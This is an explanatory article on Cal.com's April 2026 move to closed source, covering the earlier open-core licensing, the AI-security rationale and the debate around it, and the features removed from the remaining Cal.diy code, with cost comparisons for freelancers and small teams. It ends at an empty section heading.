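# Cal.diy: the open-source code left after Cal.com went proprietary

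## Before April 2026: Cal.com as a partly open product

Cal.diy is free scheduling software that people install on their own servers. It is the code that stayed public in April 2026, when the company Cal.com moved its commercial product into a private repository, saying that AI had made public code too easy to attack. Critics have called Cal.diy a crippled edition of the earlier product. The earlier product was only partly open, so comparing the two requires knowing which parts of it were free.

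Scheduling software replaces the messages people exchange to agree on a meeting time. A user connects a calendar, sets the hours when they are willing to meet, and sends out a booking link. The link opens a page of free slots, which are those hours minus any time the calendar shows as busy. When an invitee picks a slot, the software adds the meeting to the participants' calendars. The best-known product is Calendly, a closed commercial service that claimed a $3 billion valuation in 2022, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Cal.com set out to do the same job with public code, and by 2022 it worked with Google Calendar, Outlook, Zoom and the payment service Stripe.

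### From Calendso to Cal.com

Peer Richelsen, one of Cal.com's two founders, ran a hiring business called Lean Hire on top of Calendly and found Calendly hard to customise. The other founder, Bailey Pumfleet, told the story in an interview with Wright (2021), *How this open-source Calendly alternative rocketed to Product of the Day*. Richelsen looked for an open-source equivalent in late 2020, found none, and opened a waitlist for his own. He dropped the idea when another company bought Lean Hire. Pumfleet, one of the first people on the waitlist, got in touch and took over the project as chief executive, while Richelsen paid for the first year of development.

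The public repository dates from 22 March 2021, according to *calcom/cal.diy*, its entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. In April the founders launched an early version called Calendso on Product Hunt, a site where makers present new products, and it became the site's product of the month. In May Pumfleet told Wright that the project would "always be open source" and that users could "self-host the entire codebase", meaning run it on their own servers instead of using the vendor's hosted service. The founders renamed the product Cal.com and released version 1.0 in September 2021.

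OSS Capital, a venture firm, led a seed round of $7.4 million, which Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, dates to December 2021. The company's announcement, Richelsen (2022), *Cal.com, Inc. raises $7.4m Seed*, is dated September 2022 but describes the project as eight months old, which fits Sacra's date. In April 2022 Seven Seven Six, the firm of the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, led a further round of $25 million at a valuation of $150 million. OSS Capital, Obvious Ventures and the video-call company Daily.co also took part. The two rounds total $32.4 million. *Cal.com*, a 2025 review by is it really FOSS? (FOSS stands for free and open-source software), a site that examines the licensing of supposedly open products, also puts the total at $32.4 million or more.

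In an open letter, *About Cal.com, Inc*, the founders explained how they planned to make money from free software. They compared Cal.com with a conventional competitor that has 10 million customers and charges 20% of them, which gives it two million paying customers. Cal.com would aim for a billion users and charge 1%, which would give it 10 million. The founders expected free software to attract the billion users and "enterprise deals down the road" to bring in the money. They also argued that governments, healthcare providers and other regulated bodies often have to self-host, which a closed service would not let them do. The first reason they gave for consumers to prefer open scheduling was "a more secure product".

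### Open source, source-available and open core

Software is open source when its licence lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the code, including for business. Calendso was open source under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, even inside closed products. The company later moved the main code to the GNU Affero General Public License, version 3 (AGPL), which is also open source but requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to offer its source code to the users. Pumfleet wrote in *Changing to AGPLv3 and introducing the Enterprise Edition* that large technology companies had "devoured" projects under the MIT licence, and that he wanted to keep that from happening to Cal.com. His post is undated, but the change had happened by September 2022, when Richelsen described the core code as AGPL in a post about the company's long-term plans.

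Pumfleet announced a second change in the same post. The company had been writing features for large customers in private, including single sign-on (one company login for many programs) and tools for managing staff accounts. It would now publish that code too, in a directory named "/ee" for Enterprise Edition. He called this "open-sourcing" the Enterprise Edition, but the code was what is usually called source-available, because anyone could read it while hosting a service with it required a paid licence. Before the company went proprietary in 2026, Pumfleet argued in this post that publishing the enterprise code "improves the security" because outside researchers could examine it.

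The resulting product had an open-source base and some features under a paid licence, a business model known as open core. The company used that name in the repository's README, the document shown on a project's front page. In a March 2026 copy of the README, *Cal.com*, the company put the AGPL part at 99% of the "core technology" and the commercial part at "the last 1%". Its rule of thumb was that "Singleplayer APIs" were open source and "commercial 'Multiplayer APIs'" were not. An API is an interface through which one piece of software uses another. The company did not define the gaming terms, but it seems clear enough that it meant to give away what one person needed to take bookings and charge for what a group needed.

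The README of the successor project, *Cal.diy*, lists Teams, Organizations, Insights (booking statistics), Workflows (automatic reminders and follow-up messages) and single sign-on among the features that were paid by the time of the split. These are a good part of the reason a company with a sales team would buy scheduling software, so the 1% figure, whatever Cal.com was counting, is a poor guide to how much of the product's value required a commercial licence. Cal.com wrote in the old README that it had already moved some features from the commercial side to the open side, and it invited users to argue for moving more.

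Mann, a technologist who runs his own installation, quotes the commercial licence's central clause in his note *Cal.com*. The enterprise code "may only be used in production, if" the user has accepted the company's subscription terms and holds a valid Enterprise Edition subscription "for the correct number of hosts". Production means real use, as opposed to development and testing. A paying self-hoster bought a licence key and put it in the server's configuration file. The company's help page *Manage an enterprise license key* lists two plans that needed a key, Ultimate and Platform. Mann records a minimum of 30 users for paid self-hosting, so a team of five that wanted shared booking pages on its own server had to pay for 30 users or use the hosted service, which he lists at $15 per user per month for teams.

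In Richelsen (2022), *Longevity*, the founders also called the core repository "a public good" and promised that, if the company ever stopped supporting its repositories, ownership would pass to the top four contributors and all the code, including the enterprise part, would be relicensed as MIT. A new non-profit foundation would receive at least five years of funding. The company could offer this because outside contributors signed agreements that gave it the necessary rights in their work. The promise covered the disappearance of the company or its support, but did not commit the company to keep developing in public while it remained in business.

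### What a self-hoster could run for free

Without a subscription, an individual could run a complete personal booking service with a public page, calendar connections and video calls. The AGPL permits commercial use, so a freelancer or a small firm could use the core for business on the same terms. The server needed Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, and a PostgreSQL database. The operator downloaded the code, generated two secret keys, filled in a configuration file and started the program. The licence key was an optional setting.

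The operator also had to register with each outside service the installation used. Google Calendar required creating a project in Google's developer console and copying its credentials into the configuration file, and Microsoft, Zoom and a number of sales tools had similar procedures. Video calls went through Daily.co, and self-hosters supplied their own key for it. None of this required a Cal.com licence fee, but it took some technical knowledge, and the boundary between free and paid features was not always clear. An older copy of the README, *Cal.com (formerly Calendso)*, gives step-by-step instructions for sending reminders by email and text message under the heading "Workflows". That section does not mention the commercial licence, although the company later counted Workflows among its enterprise-only features.

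The company put more effort into helping people host their own copies during 2025. On 10 September it announced a partnership with Railway, a hosting platform, in *Partnership with Railway* (2025). Users could now install Cal.com on Railway's servers with one click, and the company promised them "complete control over your data" without deep technical expertise. It pitched the arrangement to both small teams and large enterprises. The post did not mention that the features for teams and enterprises needed a paid key.

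Two months later the company took over maintenance of Cal.com's Docker files. Docker packages a program with everything it needs, so that it runs the same way on any server, and many self-hosters prefer it to manual installation. Volunteers had maintained the files in a separate repository, which the company told people to use at their own risk. *Cal.com v5.9* (Puac, 2025), published on 15 November, announced that the company's engineers had moved the files into the main repository and would update them with every release. They would also build and test ready-made images automatically and publish them for download. Users still had to fix their own servers, because, as Puac wrote, "We're supporting the files, not Docker installations." Even so, the company was taking on new work for self-hosters five months before it closed the code.

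### The licensing review of June 2025

Some outsiders thought the open part was less usable than the company suggested. The review site *is it really FOSS?* rated Cal.com "Issues exist" in an assessment last revised on 8 June 2025. Its most serious finding was that the AGPL code appeared to depend on the commercial code, so the application did not work as supplied "using FOSS code alone".

Most self-hosters would never have noticed this, because the download included the commercial directories and the program started without a licence key. Anyone who wanted to run only the open-source part would have had to delete those directories and then repair whatever broke. There was also a legal difficulty, which the reviewers did not spell out. If the free code could not run without the enterprise code, and using the enterprise code in production required a subscription, then an unpaid production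 server arguably breached the commercial licence, however few features its owner used. The finding needs some caution because the reviewers wrote "appears", named no specific files, and warn readers that they work without legal expertise. They did link to three earlier complaints from others, and described the responses as "showing deflection and little indication of improvement".

The reviewers' complaint about the README is easier to check. In it, the company told people to copy the code into a public repository, and said that to "clone in a private repository" they had to buy a commercial licence. This was wrong, because the AGPL lets anyone keep a private copy and requires them to share source code only if they pass the software on or let others use a modified version over a network. A cautious business could have concluded that it needed to pay for something the licence already allowed.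 The sentence appears in the older README copy and in a later one, *Cal.com*, which already has the notice about official Docker support. The company replaced it with a broadly accurate description of the AGPL some time between about November 2025 and March 2026, roughly five to nine months after the reviewers had pointed out the mistake.

The reviewers were probably too harsh in objecting that the README mentioned the AGPL without making the other licences clear. The surviving copies do have a passage on open core and the "/ee" directory, though it comes far down a very long document, and the older copy ends with a line that names only the AGPL. The company was even less careful on a page about its policy of openness, *The most public private company*, where it claimed that "All source code is open-source on GitHub". This was not true of the enterprise code under any usual definition of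 open source.

### The project in March 2026

The project still grew. At the time of the seed round, Richelsen counted 76 outside contributors and almost 9,000 stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub use to bookmark projects they like. By 21 March 2026, the repository had 40,659 stars and 12,263 forks, or separate copies made by other users, according to a mirror of the company's GitHub page, *Cal.com, Inc*. Ecosyste.ms recorded 41,161 stars and 12,609 forks on 15 April.

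Cal.com was still developing its code in public. The company announced version 6.2 to its customers on 15 February in Puac (2026), *Changelog*, with a new calendar view of bookings as the main feature. The tagged release, the numbered version that maintainers mark as ready to install, followed on GitHub around the start of March. The release-tracking service NewReleases lists 23 changes for it in *github calcom/cal.com v6.2.0*, most of them small fixes. By then the repository had more than 16,000 commits, or recorded changes.

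The Linux Foundation's *Event Management Tools*, a directory page from the same month, listed 7,445 contributors to Cal.com from 1,255 organisations, about three quarters of all contributors to the six event and scheduling projects it had figures for. The Linux Foundation counts anyone who reports a problem or proposes a change, as well as those who write code that goes into the product, so fewer than 7,445 people had written parts of Cal.com.

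## 14 April 2026: the decision to close the code and the reason given

On Tuesday 14 April 2026 Pumfleet announced on the company's blog that Cal.com would stop publishing its production code. His post, *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, gave "one simple reason: security". A day later he wrote on LinkedIn that "Open source is dead", according to *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* on the free-software news site FOSS Force. Pumfleet and Richelsen had argued for years that public code made the product safer, so he had to explain what had changed.

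### Pumfleet's argument

Pumfleet argued that breaking into an application used to take a skilled hacker with years of experience and a lot of time, and that even then people lacked the patience to find every weakness. Now, he said, anyone can have an AI model search a public codebase systematically. He compared publishing code under these conditions to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault".

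Pumfleet said it would not be enough for Cal.com to run the same tools first and fix whatever they found, because the AI security products on the market each turned up different vulnerabilities. That left the company without a "single, reliable source of truth" about what was secure. He expanded on this in a conversation transcribed in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr, 2026). apenwarr is the pen name of the chief executive of Tailscale, a networking company, who shared the stage with him. Pumfleet said there that Claude and a GPT model give different reviews of the same code change, which would mean that a clean result from any one of them is weak evidence that the code is secure.

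Several commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, explained the problem more plainly than Pumfleet did. A defender has to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. A company that runs nine scanners and fixes everything they find can still lose its data to somebody who runs a tenth. If the code is private, the company can keep scanning it but the attacker cannot. Pumfleet therefore saw a choice between keeping the code open, with a growing risk to customer data, and closing it to reduce that risk. He conceded that closing it was "not a perfect solution".

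As an example of what AI could now do, he wrote that it had uncovered a 27-year-old vulnerability in "the BSD kernel" and produced working exploits within hours. It's FOSS corrected him in *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, noting that the flaw was in OpenBSD, one of several BSD operating systems with their own kernels, that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found it, and that a patch was already out. The case supports the first step of his argument, because people had missed the flaw for 27 years even though OpenBSD's developers are known for their attention to security. It supports hiding code less strongly, because the discovery led to a fix.

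In Vancouver, Pumfleet complained that he did not have access to Mythos, which Anthropic was restricting at the time. He said that the tool might or might not be able to break his codebase, and that he had no good way to defend against it. He also worried about what would happen when a Chinese company released a model of similar strength for anyone to download. This is a better argument than the one in his April post, because a company cannot scan its code first with a tool it is not allowed to use. But it may not have been the reason for the decision. A summary of ZDNET's report, reproduced in Ben's Bites' *Cal.com, which provides scheduling software, is moving its core open-source codebase*, describes the move as a response to modern AI tools in general rather than to Mythos, and Cal.com could buy most of those tools itself.

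On Hacker News, Richelsen defended the decision by writing that his neighbour's 16-year-old son could hack an open-source project in 15 minutes with $100 of credit for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Several people asked why Cal.com did not spend the $100 itself. Another asked whether he was worried about telling customers that the company no longer trusted itself to secure their data.

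Pumfleet hoped the company could return to open source "as the security landscape evolves". Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "if the situation were to change, we'd open source again". He gave no date and did not specify what would have to change. In May he suggested that governments might help to even out access to powerful models through export controls or legislation, as long as they did not overreach.

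### What the company promised its users

Puac gave customers the same reason in milder terms in the changelog for version 6.4. Pumfleet had written of "five years as open source champions", but Puac told customers that the commercial edition had been "source-available" before and was now closed source, and called this "primarily a license change".

Neither description quite fits an open-core product, whose commercial edition included the open-source AGPL code. The company would now keep private both its commercial code and its future work on the core, which it would previously have published under the AGPL. Puac's wording makes the change sound smaller, as if the company were only hiding a commercial edition that had never been open but that customers had been able to look at, while "all free and open-source code" carried on as Cal.diy.

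Puac promised hobbyists the code and instructions for Cal.diy "for free, forever", but only for self-hosting and at their own risk. Pumfleet offered them "a truly open version" to explore and experiment with. Neither said that the company would keep fixing the code.

Puac told customers of the hosted service that their access and accounts would not change, and Pumfleet told them their data would be safer. Puac also promised that companies paying to host the enterprise edition themselves would be invited to the private repository. Pumfleet did not mention these companies, although they complicate his argument. Each can hold a full copy of the code, so its secrecy depends on their staff and passwords as well as Cal.com's. Neither announcement addressed the freelancers and small firms that ran the free core for business.

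### The account-takeover flaw of January 2026

Cal.com had recent reasons to worry about its login code. On 13 January 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published an entry for CVE-2026-23478, a flaw that let an attacker take over any user's account. CVE numbers identify entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

When someone logs in to a website, the server typically gives their browser a token that identifies them on later visits. Cal.com's code let the browser request changes to the identity recorded in that token, and it accepted a new email address without checking that it belonged to the person asking. Anyone who supplied another user's address could get full access to that user's account. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-23478 Detail* (2026), the flaw affected every version from 3.1.6 until Cal.com fixed it in 6.0.7. GitHub, which supplied the entry,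 rated the flaw's severity at 10.0, the maximum. On 14 January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that the attack could be automated but recorded no exploitation, according to GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database.

This was the second serious login flaw in six weeks. cvelogic's *cal CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (4)* has four entries for Cal.com, two from 2023 and two from the winter of 2025–26. The earlier of the winter pair, published on 3 December and scored 9.9, let an attacker skip the password check by supplying a one-time code, which is supposed to be a second safeguard on top of the password. At the end of January, *Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings* (Underhill, 2026) reported that researchers at Gecko Security had found ways to take over accounts and read private meeting details across organisations.

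Neither Pumfleet nor Puac mentioned CVE-2026-23478 when they announced the closure, and neither did FOSS Force or It's FOSS in their coverage. A link between the April decision and the events of that winter is plausible, but nobody involved has confirmed one.

There is better evidence that Cal.com was thinking about security reports. Strix, which makes open-source AI agents that search for vulnerabilities, had been reporting flaws to Cal.com for a few weeks, and some were still unpatched when the company closed its code. In *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026), published the day after the announcement, Strix praised Cal.com's engineers and said it knew "firsthand" that they wanted to protect their users. Strix's account of the motive carries some weight because it thought the decision was wrong and had a product to sell to companies that also disagreed with the decision.

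The January flaw can support either side. It was in public code from version 3.1.6 into the 6 series, which counts against the claim that open code gets read thoroughly. But the mistake was in what the server would accept from a browser, and testers can find such mistakes by tampering with the browser's requests, without reading source code.

### Security through obscurity

FOSS Force said Pumfleet's plan had an old name, "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Engineers distrust the approach because the flaws remain and the secret tends to get out. FOSS Force thought the plan might have worked a year earlier but would soon stop working, and offered an experiment as proof.

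In 1986 a magazine printed a small Apple II utility as machine code, without the source. Forty years later its programmer, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, gave the listing to an AI model, which Slashdot identifies as Claude Opus 4.6. The model reconstructed the program's logic, added labels and comments, and found a routine that did not check whether a search for a line had succeeded. FOSS Force credits the experiment to Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the software company CIQ, but Kurtzer himself attributes it to Russinovich in FOSS Force's *AI Is Open Source's Big Moment* (2026).

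The experiment shows that AI can read compiled code, but someone attacking Cal.com would have less to work with. Russinovich's model had the entire program, which was short enough to print in a magazine. Cal.com's hosted service runs on the company's own servers, and outsiders never receive the server program, even in compiled form. Commenters on Hacker News made this point and added that probing a live service creates noticeable traffic, which a firewall can detect and block. Kurtzer was also more careful than the article that quoted him, writing in March 2026 that models could not yet fully reconstruct a complex codebase from its compiled form.

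Testing the live service is the more serious threat to Pumfleet's plan. Strix says its agents send requests to running websites, manipulate the browser, watch the traffic and find logical errors without seeing the repository. One Hacker News commenter said they knew "plenty of security researchers" who used Claude Code in this way on sites whose source they did not have. Cal.com had itself published a guest post about such attacks by Huzaifa Ahmad, the founder of Hex Security. *AI Is Finding Critical Vulnerabilities Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them* describes 90 days of automated attacks on production systems and says that AI-powered attackers can probe systems continuously. Strix and Hex Security both have an interest in making these attacks sound formidable, but a public website has to answer requests from strangers whether or not its owner publishes the code.

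The dispute depends on how many more vulnerabilities an AI model can find with the source code than without it, and neither Pumfleet nor Strix gave a figure. The difference is probably large, because a model that can read the server code does not have to guess what it does. Some Hacker News commenters defended obscurity for this reason, as one of several layers of security that make each attack harder. Pumfleet claimed only that closing the code would reduce the risk, which can be true even if it is security through obscurity. The stronger objection is that closing the code also hurts the defenders.

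### Discourse's case for staying open

Discourse, whose forum software runs more than 22,000 online communities and has been open source since 2013, made that objection most fully. Discourse (2026) accepted that AI had sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities. But it argued that much of a web application is sent to the user's browser on every visit, so closing the repository hides only part of the system from attackers while shutting out most of the people who might help defend it. Discourse suspected that the real reasons were commercial, though it did not accuse Cal.com of bad faith.

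Discourse also described how it uses AI to scan its own code. A model looks for weaknesses separately in each of hundreds of controllers, the parts of the program that handle incoming requests. An AI agent must then write a test that demonstrates each suspected flaw on a full working copy of Discourse. Only flaws demonstrated this way reach a human, usually with a draft fix. One monthly release fixed 50 security issues that the company had found through scans lasting several days. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, but Discourse put the real cost at around $50 on a $200-a-month subscription. The year before, it had spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside security scans.

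Requiring a working demonstration with each finding deals with part of Pumfleet's complaint about scanners that disagree, because it no longer matters which product reported the finding. But a demonstration cannot show that nothing else is wrong, which was the part that troubled him most. The Tailscale chief executive was more hopeful when he spoke to Pumfleet in Vancouver. He said that most software has never had a security review, and that he expected programs to become hard to attack if AI reviews every change. He described Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos as "a gift" that gave defenders time to make repairs.

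Discourse's 50 fixes are better evidence for scanning than for openness, because the company's own staff ran the scans and Cal.com's staff can do the same with a private repository. Discourse argues that public code creates "a useful urgency", because a company that expects strangers to examine its work looks for flaws sooner. That is believable but hard to measure. Outside help is a more concrete benefit. Hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches to Discourse, and independent researchers can study the code without reverse-engineering it.

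By 2026 some of that outside help came from AI. According to GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, researchers at its Security Lab had used an AI framework to report more than 80 vulnerabilities, including one that made a chat application accept any password. They published the framework for other projects to use. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* described a joint effort with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others to give open-source maintainers advanced AI for defence. It's FOSS reported that Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman appeared to be using AI to find and fix bugs. A company with private code has to arrange and pay for most such work itself.

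The help also brings extra work. The Linux Foundation wrote that maintainers had never been under more stress, partly because of the number of security reports, many of them AI-generated. Discourse had paused its cash rewards for reporting flaws because AI had made flaws so easy to find that the company could no longer judge the payments fairly.

### How much of the code is secret

Cal.com could not take back the code it had already published, because other people held thousands of forks of the public repository. The company was also about to release much of the same code again as Cal.diy. One Hacker News commenter guessed that about 90% of the production code would stay the same, including the database structure for users and security, and asked what would stop him from using the old version to plan an attack. A commenter on Discourse's forum, in the thread *Discourse is Not Going Closed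 Source*, wrote that closing the source does not fix flaws already in it.

Pumfleet had anticipated this in the announcement, writing that the production code had "significantly diverged" from the public version, "including major rewrites of core systems like authentication and data handling". Both of the winter's CVEs were in authentication, the part of the program that checks who a user is. If Cal.com has replaced that part, an attacker who studies Cal.diy's login code is not studying the code Cal.com runs. But only the company and the customers it invites into the private repository can check how much it rewrote, and Pumfleet did not say when the work took place.

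The rewrites also weaken his case for closing the code if they were substantial before the announcement. It's FOSS took him to mean that the public repository and the production system were already "two fairly different things" by then. If so, the public code was no longer an accurate guide to the production system, and customers of the hosted service had less to fear from it than he suggested. But if the rewrites were small, Cal.diy remained a good guide. Either way, secrecy should protect the hosted service more over time, because each private change makes the public code a little less useful to an attacker.

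Closing the code doesn't protect people who run Cal.diy, because their servers run the published code. If Pumfleet is right about AI scanners, attackers can search it as easily as the old repository. Slashdot's summary presents Cal.diy as a place for hobbyists to experiment, away from the closed application and its "high-stakes data". That may suit hobbyists, but a small firm that takes bookings on a free installation also has to protect its customers' names, addresses and appointments.

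## 15 April 2026: how the public code became Cal.diy and what was removed

On 15 April 2026, the day after Pumfleet's announcement, Cal.com's head of engineering, Keith Williams, explained in *Moving to closed-source* how the company had turned its public repository into Cal.diy. He listed twelve groups of features it had removed. Most served teams or large companies, but the list also included automatic reminders, which a person working alone might rely on every day.

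### Separating the commercial code

By the time of the split, the company was already building its commercial product in a private repository while still maintaining the public one. Its engineers kept a branch, or parallel line of the code, in the private repository in sync with the public repository's main branch. They compared code against this branch to find the commercial parts, then removed them. They also made sure that GitHub's automated checks passed, so that the next maintainers would start with a working program. Then they renamed the public repository from calcom/cal.com to calcom/cal.diy.

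Williams did not say how long the two repositories had run side by side. Since Cal.diy came from the public code, it probably started without the rewrites that Pumfleet mentioned in his announcement. If so, the twelve removals were not the only differences between the two products on the first day.

Cal.diy kept Cal.com's original repository, and the commercial product moved to another one. The company's README calls Cal.diy "a fork of Cal.com", which is a loose use of the word, because a fork normally starts as a copy in a new repository while the original project stays where it was. At the end of May 2026, the repository had 16,437 commits, more than 16,000 of them from before the split. Requests for the README under the old name, calcom/cal.com, now return the one for Cal.diy.

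Cal.diy also inherited the repository's stars. The repository had about 41,000 on the day Williams published his post, and the *Cal.com* entry in OpenAlternative, a directory of open-source software, showed 50,443 in late November 2026. Roughly four in five therefore came from people who had bookmarked the earlier product.

A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Cal.diy* pointed out that the repository's history still contains the old code, including the commercial features. Developers can retrieve that version, but only under the licence terms it had then.

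### The twelve removals

Removing Organizations and Teams changed the product most. A team in Cal.com is a group of users who share booking pages, and the company's plan page, *Choose your Cal.com subscription*, describes what a team can do. Round-robin scheduling assigns each booking to one member, based on who is free and any weights or priorities the team has set. A collective event requires several members to attend together. For a managed event, an administrator writes a template and can lock its settings so that colleagues cannot change them.

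The engineers removed the organizations feature, which gave a company with several teams a parent account. They also removed the permission system that controlled what each member of an organization could do, the tools for moving existing accounts into an organization, and the parts of the API that dealt with teams and organizations.

Visitors answered questions on a routing form before seeing a calendar, and the software used their answers to send them to a suitable person or team. A software company, for example, could ask for the size of a visitor's business and send the largest prospects to its senior salespeople. Williams's team removed the whole package, including the tool for building the rules, the link to the sales database Salesforce, and the routing trace, which recorded why the software chose a particular host. Attributes and segments supported the same kind of sorting. Attributes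 were labels on staff accounts, such as a region or department, and segments were groups that an administrator defined by those labels.

Workflows sent reminders before a meeting and follow-up messages after it. Instant booking let a visitor ask to meet straight away. AI Phone connected to Cal.ai, a voice agent that, according to Sacra, makes and receives calls to schedule, confirm and follow up on appointments.

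Four more items mattered mainly to administrators. SAML was the technical standard Cal.com used for single sign-on. Insights charted booking trends and each team member's workload. The booking audit logged what happened to bookings. Impersonation let an administrator act as another user, which is useful when an employee reports a problem that nobody else can see.

Losing the remaining two items affected users less. "Enterprise UI" was Williams's name for a group of screens, most of which existed to sell or activate the commercial edition: the licence wizard, the billing page, the page for buying credits, premium usernames, downloads of compliance documents and tips about enterprise features. The group also included AI translation, which some users might have wanted.

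API v1 was the older of Cal.com's two APIs. Puac had told customers that support would end on 28 February 2026, and the company shut it down on 8 April, a week before the split, according to its guide *Migrating from API v1 to v2*. Neither Cal.diy nor the paid product therefore includes v1. Self-hosters still have to rewrite any scripts written for it, because v2 requires the access key in a different place and uses different names for much of the booking data.

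Williams described the removed features as ones that "only apply to Cal.com as a managed service", and wrote that "All free features remain in Cal.diy." Neither statement is quite right. Companies with an enterprise licence had been running these features on their own servers. And in May 2026 the company's pricing page, *Simple pricing based on your needs*, listed Workflows in the free plan for individuals. Someone who moved from that plan to Cal.diy would lose a feature they had been getting for nothing. (Which of the removed features had been free software is a separate matter, since a feature can cost nothing on a hosted service and still have a commercial licence.)

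### What remains

Cal.diy is still a full scheduling program for one person. According to OpenAlternative's *Cal.com* entry, which has the most detailed feature list, users can create different types of meeting, let several people book the same slot, accept repeat bookings and take payment through Stripe or PayPal. They can also leave gaps between meetings, limit the number of bookings, require a minimum notice, and change their hours for a single date or for a trip.

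Cal.diy connects to Google Calendar, Outlook, Apple Calendar and several other calendars, and to video services including Zoom, Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Jitsi. These connections come from the app store, a collection of more than 100 add-ons within the code. Other add-ons connect to sales databases such as HubSpot and Salesforce, messaging apps and web analytics. Users can put the booking page on their own website, and developers can control the program through API v2. People log in with a password or a Google or Microsoft account.

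The table compares Cal.diy with the company's hosted service. The last column gives the cheapest plan on which the company lists each feature.

| Feature | Cal.diy | Cal.com hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Personal booking pages, calendars and video calls | Yes | Free |
| Payments through Stripe and PayPal | Yes | Free |
| Several people in one slot | Yes | Free |
| HubSpot and Salesforce connections | Yes | Free |
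| Recurring bookings | Yes | Teams |
| API v2 | Yes, without the team and organization functions | Yes, with more functions on paid plans |
| Workflows (reminders and follow-ups) | No | Free; Teams for customised messages |
| Round-robin, collective and managed events | No | Teams |
| Routing forms | No | Teams |
| Insights | No | Teams |
| Organizations, sub-teams and role permissions | No | Organizations |
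| Attributes and segments | No | Organizations |
| SAML single sign-on | No | Organizations |
| Instant booking | No | Organizations |
| AI Phone | No | Enterprise |
| Booking audit and impersonation | No | Commercial edition; the plan pages give no tier |
| Licence, billing and other enterprise screens | No | Commercial edition |
| API v1 | No | No, since 8 April 2026 |
| Server run by the company | No | Yes |

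The company has moved some features between plans. In May, one of its pages listed Insights under Organizations and instant meetings under Enterprise, while another page puts booking analytics in Teams and instant meetings in Organizations. Recurring bookings are the only row where Cal.diy offers more than the free hosted plan.

Williams did not mention the Docker images that the company had promised in November 2025. One commenter on Hacker News posted an email in which the company told him that it would stop providing public images and that his team would have to build its own. The company also told him not to use Cal.diy, because it did not intend it for enterprises. At the end of May, the Cal.diy README still directed users to an image on Docker Hub, the main public library of such packages. But Yassine El Haddad, who writes the Cal.com guides on use-apify.com, tells readers to build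 from source, saying that no image has been published.

### Reports that round-robin survives

Several websites list round-robin among Cal.diy's features. A post on longform.social lists it with collective availability and fixed hosts. *Cal.diy* on tmfnk.pages.dev also lists it, although the page's comparison table marks Teams as removed. The software company Factory lists round-robin and managed events on a page also titled *Cal.diy*, part of a wiki that its AutoWiki tool generated from the public code.

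The company's documents, however, suggest that round-robin was removed. Williams did not use the term "round-robin", but he listed team creation, team availability and team booking flows among the removals. The company also says in the README that it removed Teams. Its plan page defines round-robin as distributing bookings "across a team", so the feature cannot work as described in a program without teams. The guide *Self-Host Cal.com (Cal.diy) with Docker* states that round-robin, collective events and team availability are gone.

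Factory may have made its mistake because its wiki uses the database definition of an event type as the authority on what an organiser can offer. If the engineers removed the screens and booking code for teams but left the matching database fields, a program that read those fields could wrongly report that the features still worked. The other two sites may have copied descriptions of the old product.

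QuantiMeet, which runs a paid hosting service on Cal.diy's code, also provides some evidence. It opened its beta on 22 September 2026. According to El Haddad's review in *Cal.com*, the company says its round-robin and collective events went live on 3 October. It probably would not have needed to launch them separately if Cal.diy had included working versions. QuantiMeet's version also shows that outside developers can restore the missing features, but people who download Cal.diy itself do not get them.

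### A freelancer with one booking page

A freelance consultant who offers a paid half-hour call can use Cal.diy to connect her Google calendar, require a day's notice, leave 15 minutes between calls and put the booking page on her website. A client chooses a time and pays through Stripe, and the software creates the video link. She does not need a licence key or an account with Cal.com.

She would mainly miss Workflows, because Cal.diy will not remind her clients the day before an appointment. Cal.diy can send the details of each new booking to an outside automation service such as n8n or Zapier, which can then send the reminder, but she would have to set up and maintain this second system for something the hosted service includes. She would also have to run a server and a database, install updates and protect her clients' details. In the README, the company warns against using Cal.diy for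 anything but personal, "non-production" purposes.

The hosted free plan requires none of this work, so it is the easier choice for most people in her position. Cal.diy suits her better if she wants to keep client data on her own server or change how the program works. It could also save her money if clients book a weekly session, because it includes recurring events. The company lists those as a Teams feature, which would cost her $144 a year at the current annual rate.

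### A five-person sales team

Five salespeople might want to share a single "book a demo" link. With round-robin, a visitor sees the times when any of them is available. If three are free at ten on Tuesday, the software assigns the meeting to one of them. A routing form can first separate small customers from large ones, and a workflow can remind the visitor on Monday.

On Cal.diy, the five salespeople can have separate accounts on one server, each with a personal page. But their website then needs five links, and visitors have to choose one without knowing who is suitable. A visitor who picks someone with a full calendar may give up even though a colleague is free. The team would have to share out the work by hand or write the missing code.

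Cal.com's hosted Teams plan does all of this. Toolradar's *Cal.com Pricing 2026* (2026) gives a price, confirmed in November 2026, of $12 per user per month with annual billing, or $720 a year for five users. Costbench's *All Cal.com Plans & Pricing* (2026), from September, lists the month-to-month price at $15 per user, or $900 a year for the five. If they also need single sign-on, they have to buy the Organizations plan, which Toolradar lists at $28 per user per month, or $1,680 a year for the team.

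Some users had hoped that Cal.diy would spare them this expense. One of them, neon_nova on the discussion site Lemmy, had used Cal.com for its simple round-robin scheduling but thought $15 per user was too much for a calendar system. When the company announced Cal.diy, neon_nova expected to get the team features free, then found that the company had removed them. A self-hoster on Hacker News already had team features in his existing installation. He called them "a bit hacky", but he would lose them by moving to Cal.diy.

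QuantiMeet is a cheaper way to get team scheduling built on Cal.diy's code. It charges a flat CA$10 a month, or CA$120 a year, for a team of any size, and runs the server itself. But it planned its public launch for 20 October 2026, so a sales team would be relying on a very new company for its appointments. Cal.com's established product costs the team of five $720, and they can no longer read its code.

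### Handing over the repository

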